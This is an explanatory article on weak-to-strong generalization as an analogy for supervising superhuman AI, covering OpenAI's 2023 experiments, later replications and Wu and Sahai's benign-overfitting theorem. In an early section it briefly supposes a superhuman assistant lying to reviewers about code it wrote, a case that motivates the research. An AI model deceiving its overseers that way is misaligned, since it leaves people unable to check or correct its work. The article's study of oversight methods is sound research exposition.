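# Wu and Sahai's Weak-to-Strong Theory and OpenAI's Superalignment Analogy

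## OpenAI's analogy: weak models standing in for human supervisors

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine learning model learns from a less capable model's answers and becomes more accurate than that model. Researchers at OpenAI named the effect in December 2023. They wanted to use it as a small-scale version of the problem OpenAI calls superalignment, which is how to get AI systems much smarter than their human supervisors to do what people intend. In October 2024, David X. Wu and Anant Sahai of the University of California, Berkeley, proved that in a simple mathematical setting, the stronger model can reach near-perfect accuracy by learning from answers that look almost random. How much their theorem should reassure us about superalignment depends on how closely OpenAI's experiments resemble that setting, and on how closely either resembles a person checking the work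 of a superhuman machine.

### Why human feedback might run out

In 2023 companies aligned their chatbots mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers from a model and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and the company trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The method relies on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

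Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, expected humans to lose that ability. Their example is an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, and could not catch the assistant lying about it. In a talk of the same name, given days before the paper came out, Collin Burns contrasted this with the situation in 2023. Anyone can see what a few lines of code that double a number do. The model may still get them wrong, but what matters for alignment is that a person can tell.

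The paper was part of a plan OpenAI had announced that July. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, gave a new team four years to solve the core technical problem of aligning a superintelligence, with 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. They planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher rather than align a superintelligence directly. They would then use vast amounts of computing power to have that researcher work out how to align its successors.

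The first such researcher would still have to be aligned, and Burns and colleagues intended their method for this step. They thought the first model able to automate alignment research would already be superhuman in important ways, so human feedback alone would probably not be enough. Their stated assumptions included that the base model would have no long-term goals of its own and that the gap between supervisor and model would be moderate, perhaps four orders of magnitude of effective computing power at most.

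### The experiment

In 2023 nobody could test this directly, because there was no superhuman model to supervise and nobody knew how to measure the alignment of one. So OpenAI's team used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

Both models start out pretrained, meaning they have learned to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it but have not yet learned to perform any particular task. Finetuning is a much shorter stage of training that follows, using examples of one task. Each example has a label, the answer the model should learn to give. A pseudolabel is a label that comes from another model instead of the truth. The less capable model that supplies the pseudolabels is the weak teacher, and the more capable model that learns from them is the strong student.

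The procedure has three steps:

1. Finetune a small model on true labels. This is the weak teacher.
2. Have the teacher label examples it has not seen, and finetune a large model on those pseudolabels. This is the strong student.
3. Finetune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, a rough measure of what the large model can do when it applies everything it knows.

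The team then scored the student by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test questions right and the ceiling model gets 90%. A student that scores 75% has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that scores 60% has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR. Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gap. If the ceiling were 64%, a student that scored 62% would also have a PGR of 0.5, after gaining only two points. Calculating PGR also requires true labels, which nobody will have for work that people cannot judge.

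A PGR near zero would be unsurprising, because the training pushes the student to match the teacher, mistakes included, and a student that did so perfectly would be exactly as good as the teacher. Pretraining gives a reason to expect more. Burns and colleagues argued that a model that can write complicated code should also have some idea of whether the code follows the user's instructions. The supervisor would then not have to teach a new skill, only to "elicit what the strong model already knows". In the talk, Burns admitted to having both intuitions and not knowing which was right.

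### What the team found in 2023

The models were a series built like GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. Training the largest took roughly ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. The student beat its teacher on almost every task and with almost every pairing, though the margin varied widely.

The best results came from 22 standard language datasets, on topics such as commonsense reasoning, ethics and sentiment, which the team turned into yes-or-no questions. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 (released in 2019) taught GPT-4, plain finetuning typically recovered about half of the gap. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median recovery was lower, about 25%.

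A change to the training objective, the auxiliary confidence loss, raised that 25% to nearly 80%. It adds a term that rewards the student for matching its own current answer, rounded to yes or no, even where the teacher's label differs. For the largest students, the weight on this term rose to three quarters over the first fifth of training, after which the student's own answers counted for more than the teacher's labels.

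In the talk, Burns reported raw accuracies of about 60% for the teacher and over 80% for the student. The method improved results on roughly three quarters of the language tasks, but had little effect or did some harm where teacher and student were close in size. It also used outside knowledge that half of the answers in each batch should be "yes". The language tasks were a fairly easy test of elicitation. On many of them, the largest models did about as well when prompted with five worked examples as they did after finetuning, which suggests that the knowledge was already easy to elicit.

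Chess puzzles, in which the models had to find the best next move, were harder. The PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers, though it could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. For a given teacher, larger students recovered less of the gap, the reverse of the pattern on language tasks. Some students of very weak teachers did worse than the same models without finetuning. Results improved when training was done in stages, with a small model teaching a slightly larger one, which then taught an even larger one. Training in stages helped little on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

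Reward modeling is the task closest to real alignment work, since it is a step in RLHF, but the results were poor. The students had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. Plain finetuning recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Training the students first on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, added another 10 to 20 points. OpenAI's public summary, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), concedes that the confidence loss "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data".

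Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, and that better methods were within reach. The best evidence for the first conclusion came from reward modeling. Evidence for the second came heavily from yes-or-no language questions, which is weak support for a claim about supervising a model that writes a million lines of code.

### The team's end, and newer experiments

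The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the promised share of computing power and executives repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Fortune (2024) reported that by late August Burns and two of his co-authors on the paper, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, had also left. OpenAI has since reorganized its safety work more than once. In July 2026 it put its safety and research teams under a single leader, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

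OpenAI kept pursuing an automated researcher after the team ended. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, also reported a warning from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI is therefore getting close to building the model that weak-to-strong training was meant to align, but how to align it is still unsolved.

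Leike and Kirchner returned to the problem at Anthropic, a rival company, with Wen, Qiu and other colleagues. Their paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, both from the open Qwen family. The models had to judge which of two chat replies was better, a task much like the one that had gone worst in 2023. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The team then gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in parallel as autonomous agents, which reached 0.97 within five days for about $18,000. Most of the agents' ideas were simple and intuitive, but the researchers described some as "alien". One of these, with a PGR of 0.75, trained the student only on the half of the examples that scored best on a mix of signals, chiefly how well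 the pseudolabel fitted the student's internal representation of the data.

The best method had mixed success on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding; the second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics and made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, the score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the larger model's preferences was too crude, and they do not see the failure as a fundamental limit.

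Another reason for caution about the 0.97 is that the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned a PGR each time. The server needed the true labels to compute that score, and a person supervising a superhuman model would have no such server. The result shows that good weak-to-strong methods exist for this pair of models and that a search guided by these scores can find them.

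Methods from 2023 can also become less effective when the kind of data changes from one stage to the next. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tests this on text classification, comparing plain finetuning and the confidence loss with a new method, RAVEN, which uses three weak teachers at once. The table gives accuracy in percent, with PGR in brackets.

| Teacher and student | Teacher | Plain finetuning | Confidence loss | RAVEN | Ceiling |
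|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion to 8 billion parameters | 68.17 | 68.60 (11%) | 68.19 (0.5%) | 71.14 (75%) | 72.15 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters | 66.34 | 67.69 (30%) | 67.12 (18%) | 70.15 (86%) | 70.78 |

In both rows the confidence loss, the most prominent method in the 2023 paper, did worse than plain finetuning. The gaps here are only about four points wide, so the percentages make small differences look large, but the ordering is the same for both families of models. Rewarding confidence also makes a student surer of its answer whether or not the answer is right. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) warn that the strong model can then be confidently wrong precisely in its weak teacher's blind spots.

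### The request for an explanation

In the experiment, the researchers know the true answers and can check how the student generalized. A listener at Burns's talk asked how people labeling a task beyond their own ability would know that the student had learned what they meant. Burns answered that finding out would take "a bunch of science".

Burns and colleagues also wrote that high benchmark scores would not be enough to justify trusting their methods in high-stakes use, and that the field needed to understand "precisely *when* and *why* our methods work". They wanted to know why the methods worked so much better on language tasks than on reward modeling, what makes a concept easy to draw out of a model, and how much the results depend on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for work on superhuman alignment, and this line of research was one of its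 favourites.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) divides theoretical work on the question into abstract frameworks, which leave out how training proceeds, and studies of linear and random-feature models. It places Wu and Sahai's work in the second group. Linear models are far simpler than GPT-4, but Burns and colleagues had already tried something close to the linear setting. They froze both language models, trained only a linear classifier on top of each, and saw much the same trends as with full finetuning.

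## Wu and Sahai's theorem: near-perfect accuracy from near-random labels

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, start from the same simplification: a linear classifier on top of each pretrained model's fixed features. Within it they look for an extreme form of the effect, with three core requirements:

1. The student's error rate on new data goes to zero as the amount of data grows.
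2. The student can represent the teacher, meaning that some choice of the student's weights would reproduce the teacher's answer to every possible input.
3. The teacher's error rate goes to one half, the rate of a coin toss.

The second requirement makes the problem hard. If the teacher's mistakes were pure random noise, no classifier could reproduce them on new inputs, so the student's success would be much less surprising.

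### The model

Features are the numbers a pretrained model uses to represent an input. The theorem assumes that they are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The true label is "yes" if the input's value along one hidden direction in feature space is positive, and "no" if it is negative. Neither the teacher nor the student starts with any information about which direction this is.

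Features vary more along some directions than along others. A few favoured directions have a large variance (the usual measure of spread), and a very large number of other directions have a small one. Three exponents describe this, all relative to n, the number of true labels the teacher gets:

- p sets the number of features, n^p. It is greater than 1, so there are more features than examples.
- r sets the number of favoured directions, n^r. It is less than 1, so there are far fewer of them than examples.
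- q sets the strength of the favouring. Together the favoured directions hold a share n^−q of the total variance, so a smaller q means stronger favouring.

Each favoured direction therefore holds a share n^−(q+r) of the variance, which shrinks as q + r grows. This sum appears throughout the theorem.

The teacher has its own exponents, p_w, q_w and r_w (w for weak). Its favoured directions are a subset of the student's, and its other features are a subset of the student's other features. The true direction is favoured in both models, but it stands out less in the teacher's features. In OpenAI's experiment, the teacher's features would come from GPT-2's pretraining and the student's from GPT-4's. Since the student has every feature the teacher has, it could copy the teacher exactly, which meets the second requirement.

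The teacher trains on n inputs with true labels. It then labels m = n^u new inputs, with u greater than 1, and the student trains only on these pseudolabels. Both use minimum-norm interpolation. With more features than examples, infinitely many linear rules fit every training label exactly, and this method picks the one with the smallest weights. Gradient descent, the standard way to train such models, reaches the same rule if it starts from zero weights and minimizes squared error. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* that with enough features, the more usual training objectives for classifiers also lead to this rule.

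### Benign overfitting

A student trained this way reproduces every pseudolabel in its training set, and when the teacher's accuracy is near chance, almost half of those labels are wrong. Statistics textbooks traditionally treated a perfect fit to noisy data as a sign that a model would predict badly. Deep neural networks cast doubt on this view because they could fit training images perfectly even after researchers had corrupted many of the labels, and still predict new images respectably.

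Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens in a linear model that predicts a number. For the minimum-norm rule, a perfect fit is harmless only if the low-variance directions, "where the label noise can be hidden", far outnumber the training examples. Each training input has a practically unique combination of values along those directions, so the rule can fit a wrong label by making tiny adjustments along many of them. A new input has different values there, so the adjustments mostly cancel out. The true signal has to lie along a small number of high-variance directions.

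Muthukumar and colleagues extended this to yes-or-no classification, using the p, q, r model that Wu and Sahai later adopted. Classification turned out to be easier because it depends only on the sign of the prediction. A learned rule can shrink the signal almost to nothing, which ruins a numerical prediction, and still get the sign right. They found a range of exponents where the same minimum-norm rule fails at predicting numbers but succeeds at classification. The weak-to-strong theorem applies in that range.

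*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a small example of a student outperforming its teacher. The teacher has one useful feature, which mixes the right answer with random noise. The student has a feature that carries the right answer cleanly, plus many irrelevant ones. At one noise level, the teacher's squared error is about 0.4. The student fits the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, including the noise, but its squared error on new data is about 0.16. The remaining error comes from shrinkage. The student predicts roughly 0.6 times the right answer, so the sign is nearly always correct.

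Researchers are still studying how far benign overfitting extends beyond such models. The minimum-norm rule measures the size of the weights by their sum of squares, but newer training algorithms such as Adam and Muon favour solutions that are small by other measures. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, proved that overfitting can be benign for many of those measures too, and for data that are not Gaussian. But they also found that when the rule minimizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, overfitting can be harmful even on well-behaved data, although earlier work had shown it to be benign on Gaussian data. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) studies a nonlinear student trained on few pseudolabels. It finds that overfitting is benign if the number of pseudolabels is large enough for the strength of the signal, and harmful if it is too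 small.

### Survival and contamination

To classify a new input, the student multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The sign of the total, or score, is its answer. Wu and Sahai split the score into two parts:

score = survival × (the input's value along the true direction) + contamination × (random noise)

Survival is the amount of true signal left in the trained classifier, and contamination is the amount of everything else. The true value and the noise are independent draws from the same bell curve, so the ratio of survival to contamination fixes the accuracy:

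accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(survival / contamination) / π

The arctangent comes from geometry. With the true value on one axis and the noise on the other, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The student is wrong when the point falls in one of two opposite wedges, which get narrower as the ratio grows. A ratio of 0.1 gives about 53% accuracy, 1 gives 75%, and 10 gives about 97%. For near-perfect accuracy, the ratio has to keep growing as n grows.

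When there are far more features than examples, the minimum-norm rule is approximately the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by +1 if its label is "yes" and −1 if its label is "no". Suppose that the values along some direction agree with the labels slightly more often than chance. Each example then adds a little to that direction's weight on average, so this signal grows in proportion to m, the number of pseudolabels. Along a direction unrelated to the labels, the contributions add up like a random walk, so this noise grows only like the square root of m. With four times as many pseudolabels, the signal can therefore double relative to the noise.

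The teacher's errors follow a fixed rule, though, rather than a random walk, and the student has all the features needed to learn it. The student is protected because the rule depends on a huge number of directions, each only slightly. In Wu and Sahai's heuristic calculation, a direction's correlation with the pseudolabels stands out from chance only if it is well above 1/√m. The true direction's correlation is that large, but those of the individual directions behind the teacher's errors are not.

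The student's better features also help in two ways. A direction with larger variance gets a larger weight in training, and that weight then multiplies a larger value for a new input.

The full proof replaces the approximation with exact formulas and bounds on the random errors. The main new difficulty was that a pseudolabel depends on all of the teacher's directions, whereas earlier analyses of benign overfitting in classification assumed that a single direction determined the labels.

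### The conditions

τ_strong is p + 1 − 2(q + r), and τ_weak is the same expression with the teacher's exponents. A model trained on n true labels would approach 100% accuracy as n grows if its τ is positive, and 50% if its τ is negative.

The paper's Theorem 3.2 gives a threshold for the number of pseudolabels, m = n^u:

- If u > q_w + r_w − min(1 − r, τ_strong), the student's error rate goes to zero.
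- If u is below that threshold, the student's error rate goes to one half.

The result holds under these conditions:

- The true direction is exactly one of the favoured directions, for both models.
- The teacher's features are a subset of the student's, as described above.
- q_w + r_w > 1.
- u < q + r.
- u < (p + 1 + q + r − q_w − r_w) / 2.

Theorem 3.3 adds the condition τ_weak < 0, which puts the teacher near chance. All three core requirements then hold together.

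The last two conditions are upper limits on the number of pseudolabels. Below the first limit, principal component analysis, which looks for high-variance directions without labels, cannot find the favoured directions, so the student's success must come from the pseudolabels and not from structure visible in the unlabelled inputs. Wu and Sahai need the second limit for technical reasons and believe it is essentially tight. Some algebra shows that the first limit is always the stricter one when success is possible, and that u can lie between the threshold and this limit only if p + 1 is greater than (q + r) + (q_w + r_w).

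The theorem does not apply beyond its limits, so exceeding one does not necessarily hurt the student. However, Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate its teacher once pseudolabels far outnumber features.

### A worked example

Suppose the student has p = 1.8, q = 0.75 and r = 0.5, and the teacher has p_w = 1.5, q_w = 0.95 and r_w = 0.5. If the teacher trains on n = 10,000 true labels, the two models look like this:

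| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 1 million | about 16 million |
| Favoured directions | 100 | 100 |
| Variance of a favoured direction, relative to an ordinary one | about 1.6 times | about 160 times |

For the teacher, τ_weak = 1.5 + 1 − 2 × 1.45 = −0.4, so its accuracy tends to 50%. For the student, τ_strong = 1.8 + 1 − 2 × 1.25 = 0.3. That is smaller than 1 − r = 0.5, so the threshold is u = 1.45 − 0.3 = 1.15. The upper limits on u are 1.25 and 1.3, and the smaller one applies, so weak-to-strong generalization happens when u is between 1.15 and 1.25.

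The student fails at u = 1.05 and succeeds at u = 1.2, which correspond to about 16,000 and 63,000 pseudolabels when n = 10,000. But the theorem describes the trend as n grows with the exponents fixed, not the accuracy at n = 10,000, so a student with 63,000 pseudolabels could still be far from perfect.

With the same numbers, sampling noise hides the teacher's errors. The teacher's rule is spread over a million features, so a typical feature has a correlation of roughly 1/1000 with the pseudolabels, while chance alone produces correlations of around 1/250 in a sample of 63,000.

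Pseudolabels are a poor substitute for true labels here. The same student would need only about 630 true labels (u = 0.7) to pass its threshold, compared with about 40,000 pseudolabels. Skipping the teacher and training the student directly on the 10,000 true labels would have been simpler.

That isn't true for every choice of exponents. For a student with p = 1.5, q = 0.8 and r = 0.5, and a teacher with p_w = 1.2, q_w = 0.75 and r_w = 0.4, τ_strong is −0.1, so the student would do no better than chance in the limit if it trained on the teacher's n true labels. It still succeeds with pseudolabels when u is between 1.25 and 1.3, which is about 100,000 to 158,000 pseudolabels for n = 10,000. This case is more interesting for superalignment, where true labels are scarce and the weak teacher's answers are plentiful.

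### The simulations

Wu and Sahai checked the theorem on artificial data with n = 50. They varied u from 1 to 1.3, which gave between 50 and about 160 pseudolabels. For each setting, they trained 8 teachers and 16 students per teacher, and measured accuracy on 100 new inputs.

The main comparison uses the same teacher exponents in two settings, one where the theorem predicts success and one where it predicts failure. The student has q = 0.6 in both, with p = 2 and r = 0.6 in the first and p = 1.5 and r = 0.8 in the second, so in the second setting the student has fewer features and the true direction is fainter. The teachers' accuracy was close to chance, and Wu and Sahai report that the predictions held. As expected, students trained on true labels did better than those trained on pseudolabels.

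The evidence is modest. With so little data, accuracy rose gradually as pseudolabels were added, rather than jumping from chance to perfection. Part of the range of u in the success setting also lies above the theorem's upper limit of 1.2. An appendix adds two more settings, but the theorem predicts success for the exponents printed for one supposed failure, so this panel cannot confirm the theorem.

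In the simulations, a cruder classifier that just averages the training inputs with a given label did significantly better than minimum-norm interpolation at this small scale, a result the theorem does not cover. Averaging resembles the first few steps of gradient descent, so the result fits the common practice of stopping training before the model has fitted every label.

### Several labels at once, and a model that teaches itself

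The theorem extends to tasks where one input can have several labels, for example when a photo shows both a dog and a beach. Each label becomes a separate yes-or-no question, and weak-to-strong generalization happens under the same conditions as before.

In this version, if a task has many classes and each training example is labeled only with its correct class, then each class has very few positive examples. A student can fail as a result, even though all the labels are true. Wu and Sahai argue that the same student could succeed with an equal number of examples from a weak teacher that marks every class "yes" or "no", because each example's labels carry more information, despite being noisier. They connect this with the practice of training students on a teacher's numerical scores instead of its final answers. With only two classes, using the scores would not change their results in any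 important way.

The theorem also rules out a model improving by teaching a copy of itself. The condition for success is p + 1 > (q + r) + (q_w + r_w). If teacher and student have the same exponents, this becomes τ_weak > 0, but a teacher near chance has τ_weak < 0. So the student needs better features than its teacher, and more pseudolabels cannot substitute for them.

Better features are not always enough for near-perfect accuracy either. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) study a different class of models, including some where the student's features are more informative than the teacher's, and prove that the student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's does.

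## Why a student can beat a teacher it is able to copy

Wu and Sahai's student has every feature it needs to reproduce its teacher's mistakes but learns the truth instead. By contrast, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student improves on its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes "without incurring additional error". The difference matters for superalignment because a very capable model will presumably be able to imitate its supervisors.

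### When copying a mistake has a cost

Lang and colleagues' main example is a teacher that labels film reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible", and skips reviews with neither word. This teacher mislabels a negative review that mentions a film's "incredible stupidity". But a paraphrase of that review might say "horrible" instead, and the teacher would label the paraphrase correctly. A student that gives a text and its paraphrases the same label cannot copy the teacher's mistake on the original review without disagreeing with the teacher's correct label on the paraphrase.

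How much this helps depends on how many wrongly labelled inputs have correctly labelled neighbours, which Lang and colleagues measure with a number c. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, they prove that

student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + teacher's error × (1 − 3c/2)

Without the neighbours, the last term would be the teacher's full error. Once c is above 2/3, the term is negative.

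They tested this on IMDb film reviews, using a linear classifier on top of a pretrained language model's features. For negative reviews, c was about 0.85. The teacher got 11% of them wrong and the student at most 4% over five runs. For positive reviews, c was only 0.50, and the student did slightly worse than its teacher, getting up to 35% wrong compared with the teacher's 33%. The pattern fits the theory, though two classes from one dataset are a small test.

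The student's features matter too. A student that sees only which words occur can reproduce the teacher perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", and learn nothing more. Wu and Sahai's student could also copy its teacher. It outperforms the teacher because, as explained above, sampling noise hides the teacher's rule when pseudolabels are scarce relative to features. On new inputs, the student is nearly always right and the teacher is near chance, so they agree only about half the time.

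A penalty for copying the teacher is therefore one route to weak-to-strong generalization, but not the only one. The two theorems are compatible because Lang and colleagues prove only a sufficient condition. Their theorem also doesn't cover Wu and Sahai's extreme case. Some algebra on its conditions shows that it applies to a perfect student only if the teacher's error rate is at most 1/(5 − 3c), which is always below one half and is about 41% when c is 0.85.

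### What OpenAI's students copied

Burns and colleagues reasoned that plain finetuning on unlimited pseudolabels should produce a perfect copy of the teacher. They saw signs of copying in their experiments. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, well before the end of the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have added about 5 points of PGR on reward modeling and 15 on language tasks. Finding that peak required true labels, so these figures measure the damage from copying but don't offer a remedy. On language tasks, stopping when the student best matched the pseudolabels recovered only about a third of the 15 points.

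Students also often agreed with their teachers on more questions than the teachers got right, so they must have shared some mistakes. The confidence loss reduced this agreement, mainly on questions where the teacher was wrong.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy and trained without early stopping. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting each other's errors when finetuning data are limited. Either theory could explain this result. A larger model may lose more accuracy elsewhere by copying, as Lang and colleagues would expect, or the teacher's rule may be harder to find among a larger model's features. Making the teacher harder to copy does not always help. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the pseudolabels, students reproduced the teacher less well but were no more accurate.

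Burns and colleagues built several sets of labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error, and the students' results depended heavily on the pattern. Students quickly learned the errors when the wrong labels fell on the longest prompts, but when the wrong labels fell at random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

The team also made copying trivial by adding a sentence to each question that gave the teacher's answer and asked the student for its own. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain finetuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

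### Two students that contain their teachers

One of OpenAI's experiments is close to Wu and Sahai's setting but had the opposite result. The team took the features that a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 series computes for a set of science questions. The teacher was a linear classifier on the first k features, and the student was a linear classifier on all of them, so the student could reproduce the teacher exactly. The student barely improved on the teacher and agreed with it far more often than the teacher was right.

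The type of error in the labels again determined how much the student improved on them. When the team replaced the teacher's labels with true labels, randomly flipped to give the same error rate, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When they added random noise to the labels of a teacher with 300 features, the student removed the noise but kept the teacher's systematic errors, and ended up about as accurate as that teacher.

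| | Wu and Sahai's theorem | OpenAI's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's features | A subset of the student's | A subset of the student's |
| Pseudolabels | Far fewer than the student's features | 13,000, probably more than the student's features |
| Shared features | True direction stands out more for the student | The same numbers for both models |
| Training | Exact fit with the smallest weights | Logistic regression with light regularization |
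| Outcome | Near-perfect student | Little gain over the teacher |

The most likely reason for the difference is the ratio of pseudolabels to features. Burns and colleagues do not state how many features their models had, but language models of the time mostly had between several hundred and about twelve thousand. In the successful case of the worked example above, the student has about 250 features for every pseudolabel. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate the teacher at high ratios of pseudolabels to features, but they say this in a footnote and do not prove it.

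Wu and Sahai's formulas show why they think a student can beat a teacher it is able to copy. With m pseudolabels and d features, and ignoring constants, the teacher's own rule contributes about m/d to the student's score, and random noise contributes about √(m/d). At 250 features per pseudolabel, the teacher's contribution is about one sixteenth of the noise's. As m approaches d, the two contributions become comparable. The formulas hold only when m is well below d, so applying them to OpenAI's experiment is an inference.

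*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) supports this with a proof for a related case, in which the teacher and student predict numbers from the same features. The student becomes an exact copy of the teacher as soon as the number of pseudolabels reaches the number of features. A yes-or-no label carries less information than a number, so in classification the student should shift to copying more gradually.

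Plentiful labels seem to do less harm when the student cannot represent the teacher. In another of Burns and colleagues' experiments, an old image classifier, AlexNet, labelled 40,000 photographs. The students were linear classifiers on features from much newer networks trained on unlabelled images. The teacher's accuracy was 56.6%. One student reached 60.7%, a PGR of 58%, and the other reached 64.2%, a PGR of 42%. Labels far outnumbered features here as well, but the students had no access to AlexNet's features. Their short training may also have helped.

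The ratio may not be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's student gained extra features without any change to the ones it shared with the teacher. In the theorem, the variance of a favoured direction is about n^(p − q − r) times that of an ordinary one. If this factor is the same for both models, the condition for success reduces to τ_weak > 0, which a near-chance teacher does not meet. Extra features therefore cannot turn near-random labels into near-perfect answers unless the true direction also stands out more for the student than for the teacher.

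Repeating OpenAI's experiment with far fewer pseudolabels than features would help separate the two explanations. If the ratio of pseudolabels to features was the cause, the student should start to outperform the teacher. If the cause was that the student's features were no better than the teacher's in the way that matters, using fewer labels should have little effect.

### Weak imitation

Besides the theorem's two outcomes, Wu and Sahai expect a third, weak imitation, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers even though its features outnumber the pseudolabels.

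To model a student that can copy its teacher but still beats it, Wu and Sahai would change the assumption about variance. In the theorem, each direction is either favoured or ordinary. The teacher's weights lie mostly along a combination of its ordinary features, and the student's features also vary little along that combination. The pseudolabels follow this direction almost perfectly, and the student fails to learn it only because its variance is so low.

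Suppose instead that the direction has an intermediate variance in the student's features. By the rough formulas above, a variance 100 times higher would make the teacher's contribution about 100 times larger. In the worked example, the teacher's contribution would then outweigh both the true signal and the noise, so the student would mostly copy its teacher. Wu and Sahai still expect weak-to-strong generalization to be possible in this setting, for a range of pseudolabel counts that widens as the variance falls.

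This regime is a conjecture, but it suggests an explanation for the experiment where OpenAI wrote the teacher's verdict into the question. This made the verdict easy for the student to represent, so the student learned to copy it at once during finetuning. Whether a student copies its teacher would then depend less on its ability to do so than on how prominent the teacher's answer is among its features.

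### Other ways to limit copying

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and *From Linear to Nonlinear* both go beyond models with fixed features. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, the teacher is a linear convolutional network and the student is a two-layer network with nonlinear units. Some inputs carry an easy signal, which the teacher can use, and some also carry a hard signal, which only the student can use. The teacher uses the easy signal to label many of the inputs with both signals correctly, and the student can learn the hard signal from them.

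The benign overfitting described earlier occurs when data are scarce. With plentiful data, the student corrects many of the teacher's mistakes early in training, but training for too long can undo this improvement. OpenAI's students also improved and then got worse on reward modeling and language tasks.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* attributes more of the student's advantage to pretraining. The student already has useful latent features, and training on the teacher's outputs makes them prominent. This is close to OpenAI's original idea of eliciting knowledge already in the strong model.

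Zeinalpour and Najafi give the student almost no advantage over its teacher. Both use the same features and choose the minimum-norm solution that fits their training data exactly. The student can still have a lower error than the teacher if it gets fewer pseudolabels than there are features. With m pseudolabels, it can keep only the part of the teacher's rule that lies in the m-dimensional space spanned by its training inputs. It keeps more of the rule along high-variance directions than along low-variance ones, so it may lose more of the teacher's error than of what the teacher learned correctly. If every direction had the same variance, both would shrink alike and the student would gain nothing.

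Wu and Sahai find that a model cannot go from near-chance to near-perfect accuracy by teaching a copy of itself. This is consistent with Zeinalpour and Najafi's result, in which the student reduces the average squared error of its predictions by some amount.

The optimal number of pseudolabels depends on the data. For some patterns of variance, any fixed fraction of the number of features works, while for others the fraction has to be large enough. Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite evidence from real language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who found that adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student had much more capacity.

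### How poor the teacher can be

Wu and Sahai's teacher is barely more accurate than random guessing. The limit Medvedev and colleagues proved seems to rule out success with such a teacher.

Medvedev and colleagues' result concerns squared error, the average squared difference between a model's numerical output and the right answer, scaled so that a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1. The student learns from unlimited pseudolabels and can have any features. The main condition on the learning rule, which they call shrinkage optimality, is that multiplying all the student's outputs by a number between 0 and 1 would not bring them closer to the teacher's. The result does not cover a student whose final layer starts from pretrained weights, so it may not apply to some kinds of finetuning.

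If the teacher is also as accurate as its own features allow, geometry sets a minimum for the student's error. The condition confines the student to a ball whose diameter runs from the all-zero model to the teacher, and the student can get no closer to the truth than the nearest point of that ball. If L is the teacher's error, then

student's error ≥ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4

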